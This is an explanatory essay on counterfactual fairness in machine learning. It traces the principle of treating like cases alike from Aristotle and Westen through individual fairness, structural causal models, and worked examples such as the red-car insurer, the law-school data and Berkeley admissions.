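# Counterfactual fairness and the problem of defining alike individuals causally

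## What does it mean to treat like cases alike, and what do causes add?

Counterfactual fairness is a definition of fairness for decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, a job, a university place or bail. Under this definition, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person's race, sex or other protected attribute been different. A protected attribute, written A, is a characteristic on which the decision should not depend. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed the definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* for machine-learning systems, which learn from records of past decisions and can reproduce any prejudice in them. They based it on the mathematics of causal inference, chiefly the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

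Most people accept that fairness means treating like cases alike. The definition also bears on which cases count as alike, a question far older than machine learning.

### The principle and Westen's objection

Aristotle, drawing on Plato, stated the principle of treating like cases alike in the *Nicomachean Ethics* and the *Politics*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) shortens it to "treat like cases as like". Aristotle's fuller version is a proportion. If one person has a relevant quality in amount X and another has it in amount Y, then the shares due to them, X′ and Y′, should satisfy X/Y = X′/Y′. The formula doesn't specify the quality, so an aristocrat can choose noble birth and a meritocrat can choose talent. For many centuries people held the principle while believing that slaves, non-citizens and the poor were inferior by nature, and they saw no conflict.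 As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) explains, the principle gave no claim to equal treatment to anyone who did not already count as an equal.

The legal scholar Peter Westen turned this openness into an objection in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argued that "alike" has to mean alike in the respects that matter morally for the treatment in question. No two people are alike in every respect, so the principle would apply to nobody if it required that, and any two people are alike in some respect, so it would require the same treatment for everyone if that were enough. But to know which respects matter, a judge already needs a rule about who should get what. Once the judge has applied that rule to each person, the instruction to treat alike those whom the rule treats alike adds nothing. Westen concluded that lawyers and philosophers should give up the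 language of equality altogether.

Steven Burton (1982), in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, replied to Westen that applying a rule also requires judging likeness. For example, the American constitution guarantees freedom of speech, but those words do not settle whether a state law against hanging the governor in effigy restricts speech. A court has to decide whether the act is more like a public speech against the governor or more like a killing, so the rule that was meant to replace the comparison depends on one. Another reply, *In Defense of Equality*, argues that Westen had shown only that equality is insufficient by itself, and that we still need it because no other concept lets us recognise that a difference in treatment matters at all.

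These replies do save the principle from being useless. They don't supply the missing content, though. Someone still has to say which likenesses count.

### A distance between people

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave the principle a mathematical form that researchers now call individual fairness. They start with a classifier M, a procedure that assigns each person x a set of chances Mx over the possible outcomes (say, a 60 per cent chance of getting the loan and a 40 per cent chance of refusal). They then assume a distance d(x, y) between any two people, close to 0 when the two are similar for the task at hand and close to 1 when they are very different. A second distance, D, measures how far apart two sets of chances are. The classifier is fair if, for every pair of people,

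D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

The decisions about two people may differ no more than the people themselves do. For a yes-or-no decision, one of the measures Dwork and colleagues use for D is the difference between the two people's chances of a yes.

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) describes two college applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the distance d does not include family wealth, so d(x, y) = 0.01. The classifier gives the wealthier applicant a score of 0.9 and the other a score of 0.7. The scores differ by 0.2, twenty times what the condition allows, so the classifier is unfair.

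Whether the condition ensures fairness depends on d, and Dwork and colleagues called justifying the choice of distance one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Ideally, d would capture the truth about who is similar. Failing that, it would be society's best current approximation, public and open to revision, which a regulator might impose or a civil rights organisation might propose. But the mathematics works with any d. They also proved that the largest gap in average treatment between two groups that a classifier can produce while satisfying the condition equals the distance between the groups under d (roughly, the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for the group to match the other). So if d is based on credit scores, and one group has much lower scores than another, a lender can treat the two groups very differently and remain individually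 fair.

Whether that is a defect depends on whether credit scores are a fair basis for lending, which is the sort of question the principle was supposed to help answer. Fleisher gives the example of two universities. At the first, a model learns from past admissions records to prefer white applicants, and the preference makes its predictions more accurate because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. At the second, the admissions office adds points to Black applicants' test scores to offset possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so a Black applicant with 1250 counts as close to a white applicant with 1400. Each university satisfies the condition under some choice of d. Only a prior moral judgement tells the two apart, and Fleisher identifies this with the old problem of emptiness. That seems right. Dwork and colleagues made real progress,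 since a classifier can now definitely fail the test, but Westen's objection still applies to the choice of d.

### Criteria that do without a distance

Much of the research on fair machine learning avoids choosing a d. Four definitions of fairness recur in this work. In them, Y is the true outcome, such as whether a borrower repays, and Ŷ is the prediction or decision.

- Fairness through unawareness requires only that the procedure not use A as an input.
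- Demographic parity requires that decisions be statistically independent of A, so that the same proportion of each group gets the loan: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).
- Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, requires that independence among people with the same true outcome. Of those who would repay, the same proportion in each group gets the loan, and likewise of those who would default.
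- Calibration within groups requires a risk score to mean the same thing for everyone. Of the people with a score of 0.7, about 70 per cent in each group should turn out to have the predicted outcome.

Unawareness is the weakest of these, because other inputs can carry the same information as A. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a gay man's social-network profile. Deleting the fields for his sex and the sex he is interested in would almost surely not hide that he is gay, since his list of friends can reveal it. Demographic parity has a different weakness, because a college could satisfy it by carefully vetting applicants from one group and admitting the same proportion of the other at random.

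Equalized odds and calibration are harder to fault, but they conflict. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, which violates equalized odds. But it satisfied calibration, because Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that the maxim about like cases can support either criterion. COMPAS treats like cases alike if they are people with the same score, but not if they are people who go on to behave in the same way.

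*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups among people who have the outcome, and the same equality among people who don't. It proves that a score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the outcome at the same rate, a limit that better engineering cannot remove.

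Hardt and colleagues call demographic parity and equalized odds oblivious criteria because they depend only on how often each combination of Y, A and Ŷ occurs, not on how those numbers came about. Suppose a bank lends to fewer women than men. The loan officer may mark women down on sight, or local employers may underpay women while the officer looks only at income. Most people would describe these as different wrongs by different parties, yet the table of who got loans and who would have repaid them could be identical. Hardt and colleagues proved that no oblivious test can distinguish certain situations that differ in how the variables depend on one another. They still preferred oblivious criteria because going further would mean making assumptions about particular features, whereas Kusner and colleagues made such assumptions.

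### Structural causal models

The assumptions take the form of a structural causal model. This is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and of unobserved background variables. The background variables, written U, are factors that nothing else in the model causes. For each observable variable Vᵢ there is one equation,

Vᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ),

where paᵢ (for "parents") stands for the direct causes of Vᵢ among the other observable variables, and Uᵢ for the background variables that affect it. The equations run in one direction only. If a plant's height depends on fertiliser, then adding fertiliser changes the height, but cutting the plant back does not remove fertiliser from the soil.

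An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation with a constant, and leaves the equations for all the other variables unchanged. A randomised experiment does this physically. When a coin toss decides which plants get fertiliser, the factors that used to decide it no longer have any influence.

Suppose the plant's height in centimetres is 3F + U, where F is 1 if the plant got fertiliser and 0 if it did not, and U stands for everything else about it (seed, soil, light). The plant got fertiliser and grew to 10 centimetres. To work out how tall it would have been without fertiliser, we can use the three steps that Kusner and colleagues take from Pearl.

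1. Infer the background variables from what happened (Pearl's name for this is abduction). Since 10 = 3 × 1 + U, U must be 7.
2. Change the variable (action). Set F to 0.
3. Recompute everything else with the same background variables (prediction). The height is 3 × 0 + 7 = 7.

So the plant would have been 7 centimetres tall. Often the evidence is consistent with more than one value of U. Step 1 then gives a probability for each value, and step 3 gives a probability for each possible height.

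U stays fixed. An unfertilised plant in the next pot may be only 4 centimetres tall, but it stood in the shade. It therefore has a different U, and its height is a poor guide to how tall this plant would have grown without fertiliser.

### Three kinds of claim

Pearl sorts claims about causes and correlations into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest level is association. For example, fertilised plants tend to be taller, which could be true even if the fertiliser is useless, because the gardener might give it only to plants that are already doing well. The second level is intervention, such as the claim that if the gardener fertilised plants at random, the fertilised ones would come out 3 centimetres taller on average. The highest level is the counterfactual, such as the claim that a particular plant, which got fertiliser and reached 10 centimetres, would have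 reached 7 without it. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, illustrates the top two levels with a headache. "If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?" is a question about an intervention, while "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is about a counterfactual, because it concerns how something that has already happened would have gone with one thing changed.

Each level needs stronger assumptions or richer data than the one below. The third needs more than a randomised experiment can provide, even though such an experiment is usually the best evidence available. To see why, suppose that U is 4 for half of all plants and 7 for the other half, and compare the original equation with a rival in which fertiliser greatly helps weak plants but does nothing for strong ones.

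| Plant | Equation | Height without fertiliser | Height with fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (U = 4) | original | 4 | 7 |
| Strong (U = 7) | original | 7 | 10 |
| Weak (U = 4) | rival | 4 | 10 |
| Strong (U = 7) | rival | 7 | 7 |

Under both equations, a randomised experiment finds that half the unfertilised plants grow to 4 centimetres and half to 7, while half the fertilised plants grow to 7 and half to 10. The average gain is 3 centimetres either way. But the equations give different answers about how tall the fertilised plant that grew to 10 would have been without help. It is a strong plant that would have reached 7 under the original equation, but a weak one that would have reached 4 under the rival. No experiment of this sort, however large, can decide between these answers, because each plant grows only once, with fertiliser or without. A claim about one plant therefore depends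 on the equation itself. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) states more generally that, in Pearl's framework, a counterfactual about an individual case requires a fully specified causal model, including assumptions about the underlying mechanisms.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin has objected that the distinction between the second and third levels of Pearl's ladder lacks a justification. *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals* (2023) gives the objection some formal support by proposing an alternative hierarchy with a narrower second level. The dispute is about where the boundary lies. On either view, some causal claims need only observational data and a diagram of what affects what, while others, such as the claim about the 10-centimetre plant, typically need the equations as well.

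### The same person as comparator

Complaints of discrimination often have the form of the second aspirin question. A woman who says that a bank refused her because of her sex is claiming that, given everything else about her and her application, the bank would have approved it had she been a man. Lending statistics for women in general and experiments with randomly assigned names are evidence for this claim, but they are not equivalent to it, because it concerns one person and something that has already happened to her.

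The usual way to assess such a claim is to compare her with somebody else, which raises Westen's problem again. The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion of algorithmic fairness describes a case in which a bank refuses a Black applicant and accepts a white one whose income is higher. If the bank matches people on every recorded feature except race, the two are not alike, and the refusal looks nondiscriminatory. But if the Black applicant earns less because employers passed him over on account of his race, matching on income treats an effect of race as an independent difference between the two men.

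With a causal model, we can instead infer the applicant's background variables from his record, change A, recompute his income and whatever else depends on A, and see whether the bank's decision changes. This hypothetical applicant is his counterfactual counterpart, the same person as he would have been, according to the model, with a different protected attribute. Kusner and colleagues stress how much this differs from comparing separate individuals who share the same recorded features.

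As a reply to Westen, counterfactual fairness is more specific than most, since it defines the relevant likeness as having the same background variables. It still depends on outside inputs and assumptions. Kusner and colleagues take the list of protected attributes as given, somebody has to supply the equations, and some philosophers doubt that there is any fact about what a person would have been like with another race or sex. If these problems can be solved, the proper comparator for a bank's applicant is the applicant himself under another value of A, so the bank need not search its files for a near match.

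## How does counterfactual fairness decide who is alike?

Kusner and colleagues express the comparison between a person and their counterfactual counterpart as an equation. A is again the protected attribute and Ŷ the prediction or decision, while X stands for everything else on the person's record, such as income or exam results. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every possible record (x, a),

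P(Ŷₐ(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷₐ′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every value a′ that A could take.

The evidence about the person, their features x and attribute a, is to the right of each upright bar. It is identical on both sides because both sides concern one person. Ŷₐ(U) is the decision this person gets when A keeps its real value. Ŷₐ′(U) is the decision they would get if an intervention set A to a′ and the model's equations then carried the change through to income, exam results and anything else that depends on A. The background variables U stay the same in both cases.

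The equation compares probabilities because a record seldom reveals U exactly. Usually it only makes some values of U more likely than others, so the decision is uncertain too. When the record fixes U and the decision involves no chance, the equation just means that the person and the counterpart get the same decision. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, explains that he and his three co-authors could have left U out of the formula. They kept it because it shows how to do the calculation, which is to infer U, change A, and then recompute.

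Kusner and colleagues also considered a stricter version, in which the two decisions must be equal with probability 1. The versions differ only for predictors that add randomness of their own. Suppose a lender tosses one coin for the actual applicant and a separate coin for the counterpart. Both have a 50 per cent chance of the loan, so the lender passes the original test. It fails the stricter one because the coins may land differently. Kusner and colleagues doubted that the coins make the lender unfair, and kept the original version.

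Changing only the entry for A on a record does not produce the counterpart. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) gives the example of a male loan applicant. Gender affects job opportunities, so his female counterpart would probably have a different income.

### Features that A does not affect

A descendant of A is a variable that A affects, directly or indirectly, as gender may affect income. Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that are not descendants of A.

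The proof follows the three steps for computing a counterfactual. Let W be any non-descendant of A. The first step infers the probabilities for U from the evidence, and these are the same on both sides of the definition because the evidence is the same. The second step replaces the equation for A with a constant. The third recomputes W from its direct causes. None of W's direct or indirect causes can be A or a descendant of A, since W would then be a descendant of A too. So W depends only on background variables and on equations that the intervention doesn't change, and it has the same distribution whether A is a or a′. The same is true of any function of such variables, including Ŷ.

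The non-descendants of A include its causes. If a person's race is protected but their mother's race is not, the lemma therefore permits a predictor that uses the mother's race. Kusner and colleagues answered that the problem in such a case is the list of protected attributes, which should normally include the causes of anything on it. Some readers took this to be a requirement of the definition. Silva denies that the definition ever required it, because what to protect is a value judgement that people have to make for themselves.

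The lemma gives a sufficient condition. A predictor that uses descendants of A can also be fair if A's influence cancels out, as it can in the first example of the 2017 paper.

### The red car

A car insurer wants to base prices on how likely drivers are to have accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The insurer can observe a driver's race A and taste for red cars X, but not their aggressiveness U.

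For example, suppose X = 2A + U and a driver's expected accident costs are 100U dollars a year. Suppose also that the groups are the same size, and that half the drivers in each are calm (U = 1) and half are aggressive (U = 3).

| Driver | A | U | X | Expected cost | Price based on X | Price based on X and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0 | 1 | 1 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Aggressive | 0 | 3 | 3 | $300 | $200 | $300 |
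| Calm | 1 | 1 | 3 | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| Aggressive | 1 | 3 | 5 | $300 | $300 | $300 |

A driver with A = 1 and X = 3 has U = 1, since 3 = 2 × 1 + U. Her counterpart has A = 0 and the same U, so his X is 1. She is therefore like any actual driver with A = 0 and X = 1. She is not like a driver with A = 0 and X = 3, because his U is 3. He shares her taste in cars but drives much more aggressively.

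Now suppose the insurer leaves race out and charges each driver the average cost of everyone with the same X. At X = 3 there are as many calm drivers costing $100 as aggressive ones costing $300, so everyone there, including the woman, pays $200. With a different race she would have had X = 1 and paid $100, so the price is unfair to her even though the insurer never looked at her race. On average, drivers with A = 1 pay $250 and drivers with A = 0 pay $150, though drivers in both groups cost the insurer $200.

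If the insurer also uses race, it can charge 100X − 200A dollars. The $200 discount for A = 1 cancels what race adds to the price through X, and everyone pays their own expected cost. The woman pays $100, as would her counterpart. Kusner and colleagues prove that in any linear model with the same causal structure, an ordinary regression on X alone is unfair and adding A makes it fair. A rule against using race as an input would therefore forbid the fair prices and allow the unfair ones.

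Adding race (A) to the regression works here because race has no effect on accidents. The paper's second example is a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Segregated housing makes a person's neighbourhood depend on race, and the police make more arrests in neighbourhoods where they have more officers. Race therefore affects arrests, and a regression that predicts arrests from neighbourhood and race will reproduce that effect. To make fair predictions, the city has to base them on an estimate of U.

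### Likeness as sameness of U

The definition mentions only one person at a time, but it also constrains how pairs of people are treated. The insurer's formula depends only on A and X, so drivers with the same A and X pay the same price. The woman's counterpart has A = 0 and X = 1, as do many actual drivers. If the prices are counterfactually fair, she must pay the same as her counterpart, and therefore the same as those drivers. The same reasoning applies whenever the record fixes U, so any two people with the same U must then get the same decision.

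In defining individual fairness, Dwork and colleagues required similar people to receive similar decisions but left the distance d for others to choose. A causal model helps fill this gap because d can be a distance between background variables. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) formalizes this. It requires the distance between a person and each of their counterparts to be zero, a condition already present in *Causal Fair Metric* (2023). It also requires that a small change in someone's other background variables move them only a small distance.

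They then prove that, under two assumptions, any such distance depends only on the background variables other than those behind A. The first assumption is that each variable equals some function of its causes plus its own background term. The second is the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between two people is never greater than the total distance going through a third. The proof starts with any two people and replaces each with a counterpart, so that both counterparts have the same value of A. Each person is at distance zero from their counterpart, so by the triangle inequality the counterparts are as far apart as the original two people. Since the counterparts have the same A, only their other background variables can set them apart.

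Ehyaei and colleagues also show how much depends on the model. Consider a man whose education and income are both 1, in units that can be negative. If gender affects neither, his female counterpart has the same education and income. But suppose instead that

E = G + U₁ and I = G + 2E + U₂,

where E is education, I is income, and G is 1 for men and 0 for women. The man's background terms are then U₁ = 0 and U₂ = −2. With G = 0 and the same background terms, education is 0 and income is −2. Adding up the differences in education and income puts the man 4 units away from a woman with this record, yet under the second model the two are exactly alike. Under the first model they are not alike at all.

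Even with a model, counterfactual fairness determines only which people are at distance zero, not the rest of d. An insurer that charged every calm driver $300 and every aggressive one $100 would satisfy the definition. Silva points out that a predictor that flips a coin would too. Someone must still choose how differently an institution may treat people whose background variables differ. Ehyaei and colleagues make this choice by using a standard way of measuring lengths in the space of background variables. Kusner and colleagues let it follow from the ordinary aim of predicting Y accurately.

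U can be described by the results that a person would have had under each value of A. Two people are alike if they would have had the same results under every value. This description is more neutral than calling U talent or ability, as some papers do. Silva warns that reading U as talent, ability or true merit is mostly a teaching aid.

Silva uses these lists to answer an objection from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic. They imagined a law-school applicant with a disability that halves the hours she can study. If she does well enough to apply, she is probably exceptional, and they feared that a counterfactually fair predictor would rate her as average. Suppose she and an applicant without the disability both have a grade-point average of 3.5. She would have had 3.9 without the disability, and the other applicant would have had 3.1 with it. A predictor that averages each person's two results gives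 her 3.7 and the other applicant 3.3, so it distinguishes between them. The reply depends on a modelling assumption that nobody does better with the disability than without it.

People can also be alike in this sense and go on to behave differently. Kusner and colleagues describe a world in which some employers are prejudiced. In such a world, two equally qualified people might apply to equally prejudiced employers. One has the attribute that the employers dislike, gets no job and later defaults on a loan, while the other gets a job and repays. If their background variables are the same, counterfactual fairness requires a lender to treat them alike. A perfect forecast of who will default would give them different predictions, so it would be counterfactually unfair.

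### Effects on individuals and effects on average

A weaker criterion would compare averages. Write do(A = a) for an intervention that gives everyone the value a. We could then require only that

P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a′)),

so that the same proportion of people would get the loan whichever value everyone had. This belongs to the second level of Pearl's ladder, so it needs weaker assumptions than a claim about individuals, which is a real advantage.

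Kusner and colleagues reject judging fairness by the average effect because opposite wrongs can cancel. Suppose a bank considers 100 women. It refuses 20 whom it would have approved as men, and approves 20 others whom it would have refused as men. The average effect of sex is zero, but the bank has treated 40 people differently because of their sex. The 20 it refused have a legitimate complaint, even though 20 others benefited. Kusner and colleagues also point out that denying that such cancelling happens in practice is itself a claim about how individuals would have fared, so it also relies on counterfactuals. They are right, but this doesn't make claims about individuals easier to check.

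Counting opposite changes separately is one way to stop them from cancelling out. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test that compares a classifier's decision about each person with its decision about their counterpart, and reports a positive and a negative switch rate.

An auditor could also be misled by matching drivers on X and comparing the average prices that the two racial groups pay. At X = 3, the insurer that ignores race charges both groups $200 and looks impartial. The insurer with the counterfactually fair prices charges $100 to drivers with A = 1 and $300 to drivers with A = 0, and looks as if it discriminates. The auditor would misjudge both insurers because drivers from different groups with the same X have different values of U. Silva objects to such comparisons because the same person would not, in general, have had the same X under both values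 of A, so the gap is a difference between two sets of people and not an effect of race on anyone.

### From a model to a predictor

To build a fair predictor, someone has to supply a causal model. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption, from weakest to strongest.

- Level 1 uses only recorded features that are not descendants of A. The analyst has to know which features A affects but doesn't need any equations. In many problems there are few such features, or none, because race and sex can affect almost everything on a record.
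- Level 2 adds unobserved background variables, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the recorded features with some randomness. The analyst chooses these variables from what is known about the field, and the record then gives a probability for each of their possible values.
- Level 3 makes the equations deterministic. For example, each feature may equal a function of its causes plus an error term. Subtracting the function from the observed feature leaves the error term, which the predictor can use. The red-car model is of this kind, since X − 2A = U.

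Stronger assumptions let the predictor use more of the record. Under weak ones, relevant information can be lost, as in the test that Ceragioli and Primiero propose for existing classifiers, which is close to Level 1. In their example, a married man with a doctorate, five years' experience and an income of 65,000 has a 60 per cent chance of a loan. To find his chance had he been divorced, they drop his income and experience, which marital status can affect, and run the classifier on his sex, exam score, degree and new marital status. The chance is still 60 per cent, so the classifier passes. But his income may also reflect skills unrelated to marriage, and dropping it removes that information too.

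At Levels 2 and 3 the predictor can recover some of it. Kusner and colleagues give an algorithm, FairLearning, that works as follows.

1. For each person in the training data, draw several values of U at random, using the probabilities that the causal model gives for someone with that x and a.
2. Replace the person's record with several copies, one for each value drawn, and add that value to the copy.
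3. Fit a predictor whose only inputs are U and the non-descendants of A, choosing its parameters to predict Y as accurately as possible.

For a new applicant, the algorithm draws values of U in the same way and averages the resulting predictions. A and X therefore influence the prediction only through what they reveal about U, apart from any features in X that A does not affect. Silva compares the definition to a filter that limits the information reaching the predictor but leaves the analyst free to make the best use of it.

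### The law-school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The task was to predict a student's average first-year grade from race, sex, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affected the earlier grades, the LSAT score and the first-year grades, which left no features for Level 1.

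For Level 2, they assumed that each student has an unobserved level of knowledge, K, independent of race and sex, and that each of the three results depends on K, race and sex, with some randomness. Their model, Fair K, estimated K for every student and predicted first-year grades from K alone. For Level 3, they first predicted earlier grades and LSAT scores from race and sex. They then predicted first-year grades from how far each student's actual results were above or below those predictions. They called this model Fair Add.

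They trained the models on 80 per cent of the students and tested them on the rest. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of how far the predictions typically miss.

| Model | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Earlier grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Earlier grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add | What race and sex do not predict of earlier grades and LSAT | 0.918 |

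Fair K's error is about 6 per cent higher than the full model's, and Fair Add's is about 5 per cent higher. It is hard to say how much of this is a real loss, because the errors are measured against actual first-year grades. Kusner and colleagues thought those grades were themselves biased, so a model that predicts the bias has a lower measured error.

"Counterfactual Fairness" tested the full and unaware models for fairness on simulated data. It assumed that the Level 2 model was true, fitted it to the survey, and used it to generate students with their original race and sex and with different ones. It then compared the grades that each model predicted for the two versions. Both models were unfair with respect to race, the unaware one somewhat less so. Both seemed fair with respect to sex, but only because the fitted Level 2 model contained a very weak link between sex and the two admission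 results.

The simulation shows what follows if the assumed model is correct. It can't show how the actual students would have done if they had been of another race, and it could hardly have counted against Fair K, which rests on the same model. Kusner and colleagues anticipated this complaint and replied that researchers in causal inference normally test a method on data that meet its assumptions, and that checking the assumptions is a separate task. That is reasonable for a new algorithm, but the experiment gives no independent evidence that the predictions were fair to the students in the survey.

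### Newer methods

Several recent methods correct an existing predictor instead of training a new one on U. A simple correction is to average the predictions for a person and her counterparts. The insurer that ignores race charges $200 to the calm driver with A = 1 and would charge $100 to her counterpart. If it charged her the average, $150, it would also charge her counterpart $150, because both averages use the same two prices. The price is fair, though less accurate than one based on U.

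In *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction*, Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to predictors that output a set of plausible outcomes, such as a range of exam scores that should contain the true score 90 per cent of the time. They rate how badly each possible outcome fits the person's record, do the same for each counterpart, and average the ratings before deciding which outcomes to include. Their proof of fairness assumes that the record determines U exactly. They find that the sets are only approximately fair without that assumption.

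*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) returns to the law-school data. It uses the 2017 Level 2 method to estimate each student's ability, but keeps other information about the student too. Its method ranks each student's original prediction against those of students of the same race and about the same ability. It then finds the prediction at that rank in each racial group and gives the student the average, weighted by group size. Two students with the same ability and the same rank in their own groups get the same result.

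In their comparison of Black and white students, Fair K's error was 8.6 per cent higher than the uncorrected predictor's, and the new method's was 5.4 per cent higher. The new method left 0.9 per cent of the original unfairness, against 0.15 per cent for Fair K. It is therefore more accurate than Fair K but slightly less fair, according to a measure that relies on the same estimates of ability. Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that bias may persist if those estimates still partly reflect race.

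They also define the counterpart differently. In their model, a student's homework depends on ability and on luck, such as having a noisy neighbour. The counterpart has the same ability, but their luck is drawn again. Two students are therefore alike if they have the same ability, even if other background factors differ. This is a looser standard of likeness than in the red-car example, where the counterpart shares every background variable.

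In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) identify counterparts by rank when decisions are repeated. They studied a program that decided each week whether a patient taking opioids should get a short automated call, a longer one or a call from a counsellor. Earlier research indicates that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, so a program that relies on reported pain may underestimate their need for a counsellor. In the first week, which is the simplest case, a patient whose pain score is higher than 80 per cent of scores in their own group is matched to a counterpart whose score is higher than 80 per cent of scores in the other group. In later weeks, the method also takes account of the previous week's scores and call. The matching is valid if each score reflects a single background variable and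 always rises with it, which is a weaker assumption than assuming an additive error term.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to data from 207 patients over 12 weeks and estimated how often a decision would change if the patient's ethnicity were different. The rate was 46 per cent when the program used ethnicity as an input, 17 per cent when it left ethnicity out, and 10 per cent with the new method. For sex, the rate was slightly lower when the program left sex out (6 per cent) than with the new method (9 per cent). Zhang and colleagues note that nobody can observe the counterparts of real patients, so they had to calculate these rates using counterparts that their own method had estimated.

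## Which effects of a protected attribute may a decision reflect?

Kusner and colleagues' definition rules out every effect of a protected attribute on a decision, by any route. The usual example of why this may be too strict is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In the autumn of 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to Berkeley's 101 graduate departments. The university admitted about 44 per cent of the men and 35 per cent of the women.

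The statistician Peter Bickel and his colleagues Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell published a study of the gap in 1975. Each department chose its own students, so the researchers compared men and women within departments, and the gap largely disappeared. People often include a lawsuit when they tell this story, but *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) reports that a search for the court's opinion revealed there had been no such case.

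The six largest departments show the pattern.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |

Together these six departments admitted about 45 per cent of the men who applied and 30 per cent of the women, yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. Just over half the men, but only 7 per cent of the women, applied to A or B, which admitted most of their applicants.

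Praxis' *Projekt 9.6 Case om skjulte variable*, a Danish teaching text, reprints the summary of the 1975 article. Bickel and his colleagues found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women once they accounted for department. They traced the overall gap to earlier stages of education, where women were "shunted by their socialization" toward fields that were more crowded, less well funded and often offered poorer job prospects.

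### Why Berkeley fails the basic definition

Suppose every department at Berkeley ignored sex, and English rejected a woman who applied. Had she been a man with the same background variables, she might have had different encouragement at school and applied to engineering, which would have admitted her. Because her counterfactual counterpart gets a place, Berkeley treated her unfairly under the basic definition.

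Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, prove that in a causal model of Berkeley the basic definition also implies demographic parity, meaning equal admission rates for men and women. If changing a person's sex never changes their chance of a place, the university would admit the same proportion of applicants if all of them were men as if all of them were women. Nothing in the model affects sex, so these hypothetical proportions equal the actual admission rates of men and women. Those rates were 44 per cent for men and 35 per cent for women, so to satisfy the definition Berkeley would at least have had to close the gap, perhaps by favouring women within departments.

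Kusner and colleagues were aware of the problem. With Berkeley in mind, they included a second version of the definition in an appendix to their 2017 paper. It forbids only some of the causal paths from the attribute to the decision.

### Direct and indirect effects

In the simplest model of Berkeley, sex A affects the choice of department D, and both may affect the decision Ŷ. Sex can therefore affect the decision directly (A → Ŷ) or through the choice of department (A → D → Ŷ). To separate these effects, let Ŷ(a, D(a′)) be the decision a person would receive if the department treated them as having sex a, but they applied to the department they would have chosen with sex a′. Pearl illustrates this with a university where all female applicants keep their choice of department but change "female" to "male" on the form.

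The total effect of sex on admission then splits into two parts, where E stands for the average (here, the proportion admitted):

- natural direct effect = E[Ŷ(man, D(woman))] − E[Ŷ(woman, D(woman))]
- natural indirect effect = E[Ŷ(man, D(man))] − E[Ŷ(man, D(woman))]

Here is an invented university with two departments.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
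|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 80 | 60% | 20 | 50% |
| English | 20 | 30% | 80 | 20% |

It admits 54 of the 100 men and 26 of the 100 women, a gap of 28 points. If the women had applied to the same departments but faced the men's admission rates, 36 of them would have got in (20 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.3). The natural direct effect is therefore 36 − 26 = 10 points, and the natural indirect effect is 54 − 36 = 18 points. Someone who thinks only the direct effect is unfair will hold the departments responsible for 10 of the 28 points.

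The same calculation for Berkeley's six largest departments gives a natural direct effect very close to zero. If each department had admitted women at the rate it admitted men, 30 per cent of women would have been admitted, the same as the actual figure. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* weights each department by its total number of applicants and gets 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women. Most of the difference comes from department A, which admitted women at a much higher rate than men and received 21 per cent of all applications but only 6 per cent of the women's. Both calculations are correct, but the first averages over the women who applied and the second over all applicants.

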